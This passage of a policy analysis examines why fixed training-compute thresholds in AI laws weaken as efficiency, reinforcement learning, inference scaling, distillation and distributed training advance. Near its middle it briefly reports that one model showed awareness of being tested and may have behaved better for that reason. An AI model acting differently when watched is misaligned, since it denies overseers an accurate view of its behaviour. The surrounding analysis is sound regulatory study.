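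Each bill has to define the models it covers. Covering a model unnecessarily would burden its developer more under the MONITOR Act than under the state laws, because the developer would have to keep the model off the market until the government approved it.

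## How fast algorithmic efficiency lowers the compute a capability needs

The thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations have not changed since lawmakers chose them, but each year developers get more capability from the same number of operations. How long a fixed threshold stays useful depends on how fast efficiency improves, which researchers have found very hard to measure.

### How long a threshold lasts

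Suppose that training a model with some worrying capability takes C0 FLOP today, and that better methods and data divide this requirement by the same factor, g, every year. After t years:

compute needed = C0 / g^t

If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP in a year and 1.1 × 10^25 in two.

A cautious regulator would set the threshold below C0 to leave a margin. If the margin is a factor of m, the threshold is C0 / m, and it stops catching the capability once the compute needed has fallen that far:

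C0 / g^t = C0 / m

g^t = m

t = ln m / ln g

With a tenfold margin (m = 10), the threshold lasts about 2.1 years if g is 3, one year if g is 10, and seven months if g is 60.

Lowering the threshold by another factor of ten, so that the margin m is 100, only doubles its life, to 4.2 years if g is 3 and a little over a year if g is 60. The lower threshold would also cover many more harmless models from the first day.

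The formula assumes that the regulator knows C0, so Hooker's doubts about where to set a threshold apply here too. It also assumes that g is constant and the same for every developer, which is doubtful.

### Where the estimates come from

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates of g from 3 to 60. The ideal way to measure g would be to train models of several sizes with each year's methods and compare them, but this would be extremely expensive at the scale of the leading models. Researchers mostly work backwards from existing models instead, which requires each model's training compute, release date and some measure of its capability. Companies often keep the compute secret, and benchmarks, the standard tests of capability, stop being informative once most models score near the top.

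The lowest figure in Barnett's range comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023 and had enough information to use 231 of them. They measured capability by how well each model predicted text from Wikipedia or from an older standard collection, the Penn Treebank. Their starting point was a scaling law in which the loss falls as the number of parameters (N) and the amount of training data (D) grow:

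loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

The other letters are constants. The researchers then let N and D count for more each year, as if later models had more parameters and data than they did. The yearly increase that best fits the data gives the rate of progress. The researchers compared about 90 versions of the formula by how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance had halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This makes g about 2.7, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. A tenfold margin would therefore last 28 months, with a range of 15 months to four years.

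Their estimate implies a total gain of about 22,000 times from 2014 to 2023, but no comparison in their data shows a gain of even 10,000 times. Their analysis also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Anson Ho, the lead researcher, wrote in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that correcting this could substantially raise or lower the estimated rate. A recalculation with updated data kept the central estimate but widened the interval for g to between 1.5 and 64.

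Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, used a simpler method on models from 2023 to 2025 and got much higher figures. Scher grouped the models into levels by their scores on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each level, Scher drew a line through the models that had set a new record for reaching it with the least compute. The slope gives g for that level. The median was 16, and an average weighted by Scher's judgement of each level was 57, rounded to 60 in the title.

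Individual levels gave values of g from 2 to 30,000, so the method is sensitive to a few unusual models. For example, the first model at one level was Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less, although training had not become ten times more efficient in that week. Removing Grok 3 and another compute-heavy model lowered the weighted average to 44 and left the median at 16. Taking other studies into account as well, Scher estimates that g is about 20, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

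Direct comparisons between models also suggest fast progress. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B took about a tenth of the training compute of its Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, and outperformed it. One commenter considered Scher's method unreliable but still expected the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model to fall about thirteenfold in a year. Scher's estimate was twentyfold. But the commenter thought such figures overstate real progress, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks.

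### Why the figures differ so much

Ho and colleagues studied only the main training run and how well models predict text. Benchmark scores also reflect fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training on other models' outputs. Scher's figures mostly leave out the compute used for these methods, so any gain from them appears to have needed no extra compute.

Scher also measured how quickly developers can match an existing model with less compute. This can be faster than the leaders' progress, because followers already know that the result is possible and can learn from the leading models' outputs. This speed is more relevant to a threshold, since the law is meant to cover anyone who reaches the capability later. But compute has to be counted as the law defines it. The European Commission includes reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation, so the g that applies to its threshold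 is probably lower than Scher's figures.

Other estimates fall in between. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many benchmarks on one scale and gives a central estimate of 6, with a range of 1 to 50. Scher points out that this result depends heavily on how capability rises with compute in just 12 of Meta's Llama models. In the Epoch AI article, Ho's best guess for all stages of training together is 10, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, though Ho says the guess might change from day to day.

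The newest estimates still differ. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a factor of about 6 a year for modern models, while *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) draws on several slower estimates. One of these tracks the price of running open models that reach a fixed score on a difficult science test. Adjusted for cheaper hardware, that price fell by a factor of 3.22 a year. This is close to the original estimate from Ho and colleagues, although it measures the cost of running a model, not of training it.

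| Source | Basis | g (interval) | Life of a tenfold margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.7 (1.8–6.3) | 2.3 years (15 months to 4 years) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Many benchmarks on one scale | 6 (1–50) | 15 months (7 months to no limit) |
| Scher | Benchmark records, 2023–2025, and other studies | 20 (2–200) | 9 months (5 months to 3.3 years) |
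| Epoch AI | Ho's best guess from the literature | 10 (2–50) | 1 year (7 months to 3.3 years) |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Prices of open models | 3.2 (1.5–6.8) | 2 years (14 months to 5.3 years) |

The last column applies the formula to each estimate. The intervals are too wide to predict exactly when a threshold will expire, but none of the central estimates supports leaving a threshold with a tenfold margin unchanged for even three years.

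Progress may also be speeding up. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is now making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The estimate covers progress as a whole, not efficiency alone. But if efficiency also improved twice as fast, each year would bring two years' worth of gains and g would be squared, so a g of 3 would become 9, and a tenfold margin would last about one year instead of two. At first, only the company that made the improvements would benefit.

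### Methods that mainly help large runs

A single g may not fit every developer, because some improvements are scale-dependent, saving a larger share of the compute in a large training run than in a small one.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with old and new methods to compare how much compute they needed. They compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, an older design it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Most of the smaller improvements they tested, such as changes to the way a model represents word order, saved less than half the compute, and their benefit barely changed with scale.

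The researchers then extended these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, roughly where the trend among notable models stood in 2023, though far below the largest runs. They estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times since 2012, which makes g about 2.1. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this gain came from the move to the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. For a run of 10^16 operations, the total gain over the same 11 years might be about 20 times. That would make g 1.3, and a tenfold margin would last more than eight years.

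According to Epoch AI, the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 operations, and the 2023 estimate extrapolates to runs more than 100,000 times larger. The study also leaves out reinforcement learning and did not test improvements in training data, which Ho thinks may explain much of the progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists efficiency estimates at several scales among the data that researchers still need.

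In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) uses invented numbers to show how scale dependence can distort a company's measurements of its efficiency gains. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so efficiency seems to have improved by a factor of 3.3. But part of that gain comes from the larger training run. With only 10^25 FLOP, the 2026 methods would produce a weaker model, which the 2025 methods could match with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the improvement at constant compute is only a factor of 2.5.

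The lower number is the better guide for a threshold, because a developer that wants to stay below the threshold can't keep increasing its compute. By that number, a tenfold margin would last 2.5 years instead of 1.9. Davidson guesses that companies measure progress every few months. If so, their compute grows little between measurements and the distortion is small.

Over longer periods the difference may matter more. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. It estimates that, from 2017 to 2025, efficiency doubled about every 7 months for developers whose runs grew in line with the historical trend, but only about every 13 months for those whose runs stayed at 10^18 FLOP. A tenfold margin would last just under two years in the first case and more than three and a half in the second.

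Forethought argues that if most gains depend on scale, a ban on training above a threshold would stay effective for longer than a g of 3 implies, and governments would have less need to also restrict research into better methods. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some research restrictions to hold AI back for more than a few months. Forethought's argument is stronger for a low limit than for a high one. A developer with 10^22 FLOP can make little use of methods that help at 10^25, but one just below the EU threshold works at nearly the same scale as its larger competitors and can use most of the same methods.

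### Wider access and a moving frontier

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of rising efficiency. The access effect is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that each developer can get a better model for the same money.

When efficiency is defined by cost, it includes cheaper chips as well as better methods. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Cheaper chips don't reduce the number of operations a capability needs, but they let more developers afford a run above a threshold.

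To show how the effects combine, the three researchers imagine a large developer, a medium-sized company and an individual, each with a fixed budget. The large developer reaches a new capability first, then the company, then the individual. By then the large developer has moved on to capabilities the others still can't reach. In practice the gap may be wider, because leading companies have raised their spending faster than others and now publish less about their methods. The gap narrows when better performance stops being useful. For example, programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a larger budget gains almost nothing.

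The formula for how long a threshold lasts also gives the delay between the first developer to reach a capability and a later one, if m is the ratio of their compute. Suppose a leading company uses 10^26 FLOP to reach a dangerous capability and a small group can afford 10^24. The group will catch up in about 4.2 years if g is 3, or two years if g is 10. Pilz and colleagues want governments to use this time to prepare, while the leading developers test their models and share what they find. They conclude that overseeing the largest developers can address the most severe risks, at least for a time. But they warn that some capabilities, perhaps in biotechnology, may favour attackers even when defenders have better models.

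### Missing new models while covering old ones

The two effects can make a fixed threshold both too high and too low. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was the first model to exceed 10^25 FLOP, according to Pilz and colleagues. It scores 21.5 on the benchmark index that Scher used. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, from September 2025, scores 65.9 with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. On these figures, the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers GPT-4 but not the much stronger DeepSeek model.

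The comparison is imperfect because the compute estimates in Scher's data mostly omit later training stages, so DeepSeek's total under the law could be higher, and because benchmark scores do not measure danger. But the formula predicts the same pattern. If g is 3, methods will be 27 times more efficient three years after a legislature adopts a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A new model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP will then match one trained with 2.2 × 10^26 at the start, yet the law will not cover it. The law will still cover a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP when the threshold was adopted, though a developer could by then match it with 7.4 × 10^23.

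Moving the threshold in either direction would reduce one of these errors and increase the other. Heim and Koessler therefore think it is unclear which way a threshold should move. Rising efficiency is a reason to lower it. Reasons to raise it include evidence that the models it covers pose little risk, and the growing number of smaller developers that cross it as computing gets cheaper. Under the EU's law, a developer can get a model exempted from the threshold by showing that it is no longer among the most advanced, but the American state laws have no such exception.

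Effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some starting date, would in principle correct both errors. Heim and Koessler consider it a better proxy for risk but much harder to measure. The regulator would need an agreed value of g, which can change with the model chosen as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of ever larger models whose efficiency grows by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM but not at all compared with a standard transformer.

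Rising efficiency also makes models below the threshold harder to find. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that, if efficiency triples each year (g = 3), a training run that needed 10,000 advanced chips in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 two years later. Inspectors would have to monitor many more sites to detect runs that small. Barnett argues that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

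### How far the chemical comparison holds

A developer that trains more efficiently still needs compute, just as a chemist with a better process still needs the controlled precursor. A regulator can therefore catch the developer again by lowering the compute threshold, whereas drug authorities must identify a new chemical when producers switch to an unlisted substitute. Most of the evidence on precursors concerns substitution, including the change of starting material in Mexico and the succession of fentanyl precursors, so it reveals little about how quickly efficiency gains weaken a quantity limit. The closest case is the small-batch technique that weakened American purchase limits on cold medicine, but nobody could separate its effect from that of producers spreading their purchases across more buyers.

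Chemistry also limits how efficient a process can become. One that already turns half of its precursor into the drug can at most double its yield. INCB's estimates of how much fentanyl three tonnes of precursor could have yielded ranged from 1.4 to 3.3 tonnes, and the highest is about 2.4 times the lowest. If g is 3, AI developers improve efficiency by that factor in less than ten months, and nobody knows how much further they can improve it.

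The UN drug treaty controls a listed chemical in any amount, so a producer can't escape the controls by using a more efficient process. That is possible only where national law sets a quantity limit. A compute threshold is always a quantity limit, so it has the same weakness.

Drug producers have often changed their methods in response to a control, and regulators could not easily predict when. AI developers improve efficiency with or without a threshold, so a legislature can estimate roughly how long a compute threshold will last before adopting it. Drug authorities can rarely make that estimate before listing a new chemical.

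## Capability gained outside the main training run

The standard formula for training compute covers only pretraining, but much of the improvement in AI models since 2024 has come from other methods. Developers now also train models with reinforcement learning after pretraining, let them reason at length before answering, and train them on the outputs of stronger models (distillation). Each of these methods can raise a model's capability by much more than it raises the count of operations.

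Caputo (2025) argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that AI laws largely assume bigger pretraining runs lead to more capable models, at a time when companies were turning to other methods. This criticism applies more to the thresholds lawmakers chose than to their rules for counting compute, because the EU and the three American states all include reinforcement learning in the total. They mostly leave out inference compute and distillation.

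### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

The best public evidence of how much reinforcement learning adds comes from pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning starts. If two models have the same loss but very different abilities, the difference probably arose after pretraining.

Companies almost never published their pretraining loss until 22 November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), released the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), responded on 4 December with his own company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan also led the 2020 study of scaling laws behind the standard formula. The two were debating whether companies should limit pretraining loss, but their figures also matter for compute thresholds.

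The loss figures and Anthropic's scores in the table come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of Kaplan's article. The last column comes from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Epoch AI's index combines many benchmarks into one scale, and Anthropic calculates its own version of the index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's version of the index | Epoch AI's public index |
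|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.6 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) notes that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so the Claude figures can't be compared with OpenAI's.

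OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o on Anthropic's version of the index, at nearly the same loss. On the public index the gap is 18 points, about two and a half times the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4.5 predicted text clearly better than o3 but scored 12 points lower on Anthropic's version and almost 10 lower on the public one, where the two models' margins of error don't overlap. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan concludes that loss indicates the least a model is likely to be able to do, but not the most.

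These figures show that capability varies among models of similar pretraining quality, but they don't measure compute. Loss depends on data and methods as well as on the number of operations, so two models with equal loss may have had pretraining runs of different sizes. The figures also don't show how much compute went into reinforcement learning, which can determine whether the law covers a model. If pretraining took 8 × 10^24 FLOP and reinforcement learning added 5%, the total would be 8.4 × 10^24, below the EU threshold. If reinforcement learning added 50%, the total would be 1.2 × 10^25 and the law would cover the model. The gain in capability could be the same in both cases.

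The scores also mix the effects of training with those of longer reasoning. Epoch AI tested o1 and o3 at their "high" settings and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a thinking budget of 64,000 tokens, so part of the gain came from extra computation during the test.

Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning, but timing alone is weak evidence that they caused it. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist looked at the companies separately in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, but Anthropic's did so only in late 2025, possibly because Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later. That explanation would compete with METR's guess that AI's own contribution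 to research caused most of Anthropic's acceleration.

Reinforcement learning is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because pretraining was also improving. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, its strongest released model in late 2026. The change was sharper at OpenAI, whose loss on a fixed sample of its own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year, seven times as fast, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). In early 2025, Caputo had cited growing evidence that pretraining might be "hitting a wall". The later figures show that it wasn't, but they can't separate the effect of more compute from that of better methods.

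### Longer reasoning when a model runs

A finished model can use more computation on a question by writing a longer chain of reasoning, or by producing many answers and choosing among them. Neither method changes its parameters, so its training compute stays the same. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could make a model below a threshold as powerful as models above it, which would threaten the whole approach of using compute thresholds.

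How far a model can improve this way depends on the technique. According to the same paper, many techniques reach a plateau, after which more compute doesn't help. Someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times its usual inference compute might not be able to use most of it well, and researchers would need substantial time to get past the plateau. But the paper also includes a chart from ARC Prize, which runs a reasoning test, in which performance keeps improving as compute rises by a factor of 10,000.

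Plateaus offer less protection once developers can train a model to make better use of long reasoning. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) describes reinforcement learning as the dominant method for this and notes that it can require very little data and compute. A developer could therefore add only a little to the compute counted toward a legal threshold and get a model that improves a great deal when it reasons for longer.

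The thresholds in force don't count the computation a model uses to answer its users. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that they all apply to cumulative training compute, although some heavy uses of a model can take about as much computation as a small training run. The European Commission does count inference when a model writes training data for another model, but that computation is part of building the second model.

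Adding ordinary use to the total would give strange results. Take a model with 100 billion active parameters that writes a billion replies a day, each 500 tokens long. At two operations per parameter per token:

daily inference = 2 × 10^11 × (10^9 × 500) = 10^23 FLOP

Total inference compute mainly reflects how popular a model is. In 100 days of writing emails and recipes for users, the model would use 10^25 FLOP. Spending ten million tokens on one very hard problem would add only 2 × 10^18 FLOP, but it would reveal much more about what the model can do at its best.

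Compute per task would be a better proxy for capability than training compute. But a developer can't state it before training, and loses control over it once other people can run the model on their own machines. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* also expects serious problems with counting inference compute toward the threshold. It suggests that legislators might keep the 10^26 threshold for pretraining and add a second, smaller one. They would still have to decide what kind of use should bring a smaller model under the law.

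### Distillation and the dispute over Chinese models

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* describes distillation as giving a deployed model abilities that were first produced in another training run. A small distilled model can therefore be much more capable than one would expect from its own training compute.

The most prominent public accusation of large-scale distillation is a September advisory on Chinese AI companies from three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026). The agencies allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They accept that distillation is a legitimate and useful research technique, but object that these companies violated the American developers' terms of use and made distillation the core of their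 strategy, which made development faster and cheaper. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the true cost of the data.

China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless on 9 September. A ministry spokesperson described distillation as a common and neutral practice among developers everywhere, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard, according to the state-run Global Times (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

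Both governments therefore accept that distillation is an ordinary technique, but they disagree about whether these companies used it improperly. The American agencies also make a strong claim about how much it achieved, calling it the core of the companies' work and not just a supplement.

The advisory's section on DeepSeek describes distillation between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train the R1 and V3 models, but lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the source models. Epoch AI dates the release of R1 to January 2025, GPT-5 to August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to late September. DeepSeek may have used the newer models for later versions, but they can't have contributed to the original R1. The error, if it is one, doesn't disprove the general accusation, but it is a reason not to rely on the advisory's details.

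Token counts don't show how much of a model's capability comes from distillation, because worked solutions from a stronger model can teach much more per token than ordinary web text. Ten billion distilled tokens would be only 0.1% of a ten-trillion-token pretraining set but could account for a much larger share of capability. Measuring their contribution would require training the same model with and without the distilled data and comparing the results. Until someone publishes such a test for the Chinese models, the agencies' use of "core" is a judgement about strategy rather than a measured share of capability.

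For a compute threshold, the small number of tokens is the main difficulty. Suppose the stronger model has 500 billion active parameters and writes ten billion tokens:

compute to write the data = 2 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^10 = 10^22 FLOP

That is one-thousandth of the EU threshold. The Commission's method would normally count this compute, but not the far larger amount used to train the stronger model. The American state laws don't mention either one.

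### What a wider count can catch

Reinforcement learning is still training, and the legal totals already include the compute it uses. This is an advantage over the drug treaty, under which most unlisted chemicals need their own listing. The Commission's definition covers nearly any compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, much as China's listing of all derivatives of a certain type covers chemicals that nobody has made yet.

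But a wider count still measures only operations, and a small number of operations can add a lot of capability. A gain equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute is within the range Hooker cites for techniques applied after the main run. With that gain, a model pretrained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP would perform like one trained with 2 × 10^25, though its legal total might hardly change. The count will work better if reinforcement learning runs grow to rival pretraining in size, and Kaplan expects developers to keep needing a great deal of compute for reinforcement learning, synthetic data and experiments.

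Someone also has to check the total compute, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the EU, the United States and the UK all lack an independent technical means of doing so. Reinforcement learning makes such a check harder to design because much of it consists of a model generating attempts at tasks, which may look like ordinary use from the outside.

Narrow rules can also push developers towards a substitute, just as early American precursor laws that covered powder but not tablets pushed illicit drug makers towards tablets. Kaplan fears that limits on pretraining alone would lead companies to build smaller models and rely more on reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue high scores by undesirable means. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic audited four related models for misaligned behaviour. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 and the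 largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67, where lower is better. Kaplan treats this evidence as preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness of being tested and may have behaved better for that reason. A threshold that counts both kinds of training reduces the incentive to substitute, but some remains if the same amount of compute adds more capability in reinforcement learning than in pretraining.

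Barnett suggests that if reaching a dangerous level of capability takes a lot of inference compute, only large clusters may be able to supply it, and governments could already be monitoring those. Whether monitoring large clusters works depends on how many tasks someone wants to run. The ten-million-token problem above would take one Nvidia A100 chip about four and a half hours at 40% of its rated speed. In practice, a model that large needs several chips and usually runs less efficiently, but it still needs far less than a data centre. Running 10,000 such problems in a day would take more than 1,800 chips, which would be much harder to hide from a monitoring system.

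The defence therefore works fairly well against someone who wants to run thousands of AI researchers at once, but poorly against someone who needs one dangerous answer. Barnett acknowledges that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips for training and then run on a single cluster of only a few, so containing a dangerous model would mean controlling much smaller installations. The defence also depends on a monitoring system that Barnett proposes but current threshold laws do not create.

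A broader alternative is to count a company's activities instead of a model's training. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want to limit all the compute that AI companies use to improve capabilities. They would rather include harmless work than leave out work that speeds up progress, and they want a definition that still works if companies relabel what they do. Their limit would cover experiments and data generation that are not part of any single training run. But they treat activities that use little compute as negligible, and that assumption may fail for distillation and some low-compute training for longer reasoning.

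A distilled model depends on a stronger one, which the law may already cover, so tests of the stronger model could warn regulators what models distilled from it might soon be able to do. But the legal duties attached to the stronger model don't pass to the distilled one. The new model's developer may be in another country, may remove the original's safeguards or never reproduce them, and can combine the outputs of several models with training of its own. The same set of outputs can also train any number of models, unlike a tonne of precursor, which makes a limited amount of drug.

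The legal count for the new model could instead include the stronger model's training compute. That would catch serious distillation, but a student who trained a small model on a thousand answers from a model above 10^26 would legally have a frontier model. So would many developers who train on web pages, since some of those pages contain AI-written text. Drug regulators have the same problem with common industrial chemicals. Listing them would burden thousands of lawful users, and regulators often rely on suppliers to notice suspicious orders. The three US agencies take a similar approach to distillation by asking American AI companies to look for unusual use of their models and share what they find.

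## Training spread across many sites

Distributed training changes where the operations take place but, unlike distillation, does not reduce the number a model needs. Its effect on a rule therefore depends on whether the rule measures the training run or the site.

A compute threshold applies to the total compute used across all sites. If three data centres each perform 4 × 10^24 operations in training the same model, the total is 1.2 × 10^25, which is over the EU threshold.

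Other rules depend on the size of a data centre or cluster (a group of linked chips). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes one in the revoked American executive order, which required cloud companies to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second with networking of over 100 gigabits a second. That speed requires about 320,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. At 40% of its rated speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in 29 days. An inspector can find a building that holds such a cluster much more easily than a training run, but the rule only helps if large runs take place in such buildings. It doesn't add together the smaller clusters used for a single run, just as the American purchase limits on cold medicine applied to each customer and didn't add together what several people bought.

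A compute threshold and a rule on cluster size can support each other. In the international regime that Barnett analyses, states would ban training above a compute threshold and move every cluster above a certain size into monitored data centres, where inspectors could detect banned runs. Distributed training mainly threatens the cluster rule, and the threshold would be harder to check without it.

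### Why training needs fast links

In pretraining, the chips process a batch of text, calculate how each parameter should change, and share the results before starting the next batch. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that the chips update each other several times a second. The changes cover every parameter, so the chips have to send more data when training a larger model.

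Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates what would happen over a household connection that uploads 60 megabits a second. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters. At 32 bits for each, sending and receiving one set of changes would take:

2 × (671 × 10^9) × 32 / (60 × 10^6) ≈ 7.2 × 10^5 seconds, or about 8 days

The model needed about 235,000 updates, so training it this way would take more than 5,000 years.

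Researchers have reduced the traffic between sites by letting each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes, and by compressing what they send. DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, let sites communicate 500 times less often with only a small loss in performance.

Training becomes less efficient as it is spread across more sites. Epoch AI interprets later tests as showing that going from one site to eight was equivalent to losing a third of the training compute. A simple extrapolation to 10,000 sites implies that a run would need six times as many operations for the same result. A threshold on total compute is therefore stricter for distributed runs. At that ratio, a model that takes 5 × 10^24 FLOP in one data centre would take 3 × 10^25 across 10,000 sites, which is over the EU threshold.

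Newer methods may reduce this penalty. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), Douillard, Rush and colleagues divided Google's chips into eight groups that trained without waiting for each other. The resulting models, with up to 9 billion parameters, matched conventionally trained ones while using about a hundredth of the bandwidth. The method was designed mainly for reliability. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, it kept the chips doing useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for the conventional method. The models actually trained were small, and the largest run by compute, a 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens, took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP.

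Google DeepMind (2026) also used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. Those links are at least 20 times slower than the speed in the revoked order's cluster test. A regulator that relied on fast networking to recognise a training cluster could therefore miss sites joined by slower links that are still good enough for training, at least for models of that size.

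### The largest public runs over the internet

The start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 in 2024 on machines that communicated over the internet. It has 10 billion parameters and learned from a trillion tokens, so the standard formula gives:

6 × 10^10 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^22 FLOP

This is about 1/170 of the EU threshold. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report a larger run of their own in *Covenant-72B* and give the size and training data of two earlier runs. The compute estimates in the table come from applying the same formula to those figures.

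| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Estimated FLOP | Times below 10^25 | Times below 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 170 | 1,700 |
| Consilience 40B (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 35 | 350 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 21 | 210 |

Lidin and his colleagues call Covenant-72B the largest run of its kind, and nobody appears to have published a larger one as of December 2026. Both it and Consilience 40B, from the start-up Nous Research, took more than 10^23 FLOP to train, the EU's indicator that a model is general-purpose.

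Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained conventionally on nearly twice as many tokens, scored 65.6%. That is a good result for training across many sites, but Llama 2 dates from 2023. Consilience 40B used almost five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 but scored lower on all seven tests in the comparison, another sign that compute is only a loose guide to capability.

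Slow links were no longer the main obstacle for Covenant-72B. Its machines spent about 70 seconds communicating after every 20 minutes of training, while those training INTELLECT-1, a model one-seventh the size, spent 8.3 minutes after every 38. Covenant-72B's run was small because it had few chips. An average of 17 participants contributed at any time, most of them probably with little more than the required minimum of eight Nvidia B200 chips. These data-centre chips are expensive, so the participants were unlikely to be typical home users.

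The batch sizes and timings in the paper imply that the network processed about 157,000 tokens a second in training, performing about 7 × 10^16 operations a second. At that speed it would need nearly five years to reach 10^25 operations and 47 years to reach 10^26. Epoch AI estimated the network's effective speed at 9 × 10^17 operations a second, but at that speed the whole run would have taken only six days.

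### Companies that link their own data centres

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) argues that policymakers often confuse two kinds of training that rely on the same technical advances. In one, a company coordinates a run across its own distant data centres. In the other, many contributors pool their machines and, in the purest form, nobody is in charge. The paper uses "decentralised" only for the second kind.

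Frontier developers already use the first kind. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5, though neither company has disclosed how far apart the sites were. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* reports that Nvidia tested the approach on a 340-billion-parameter model, using two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

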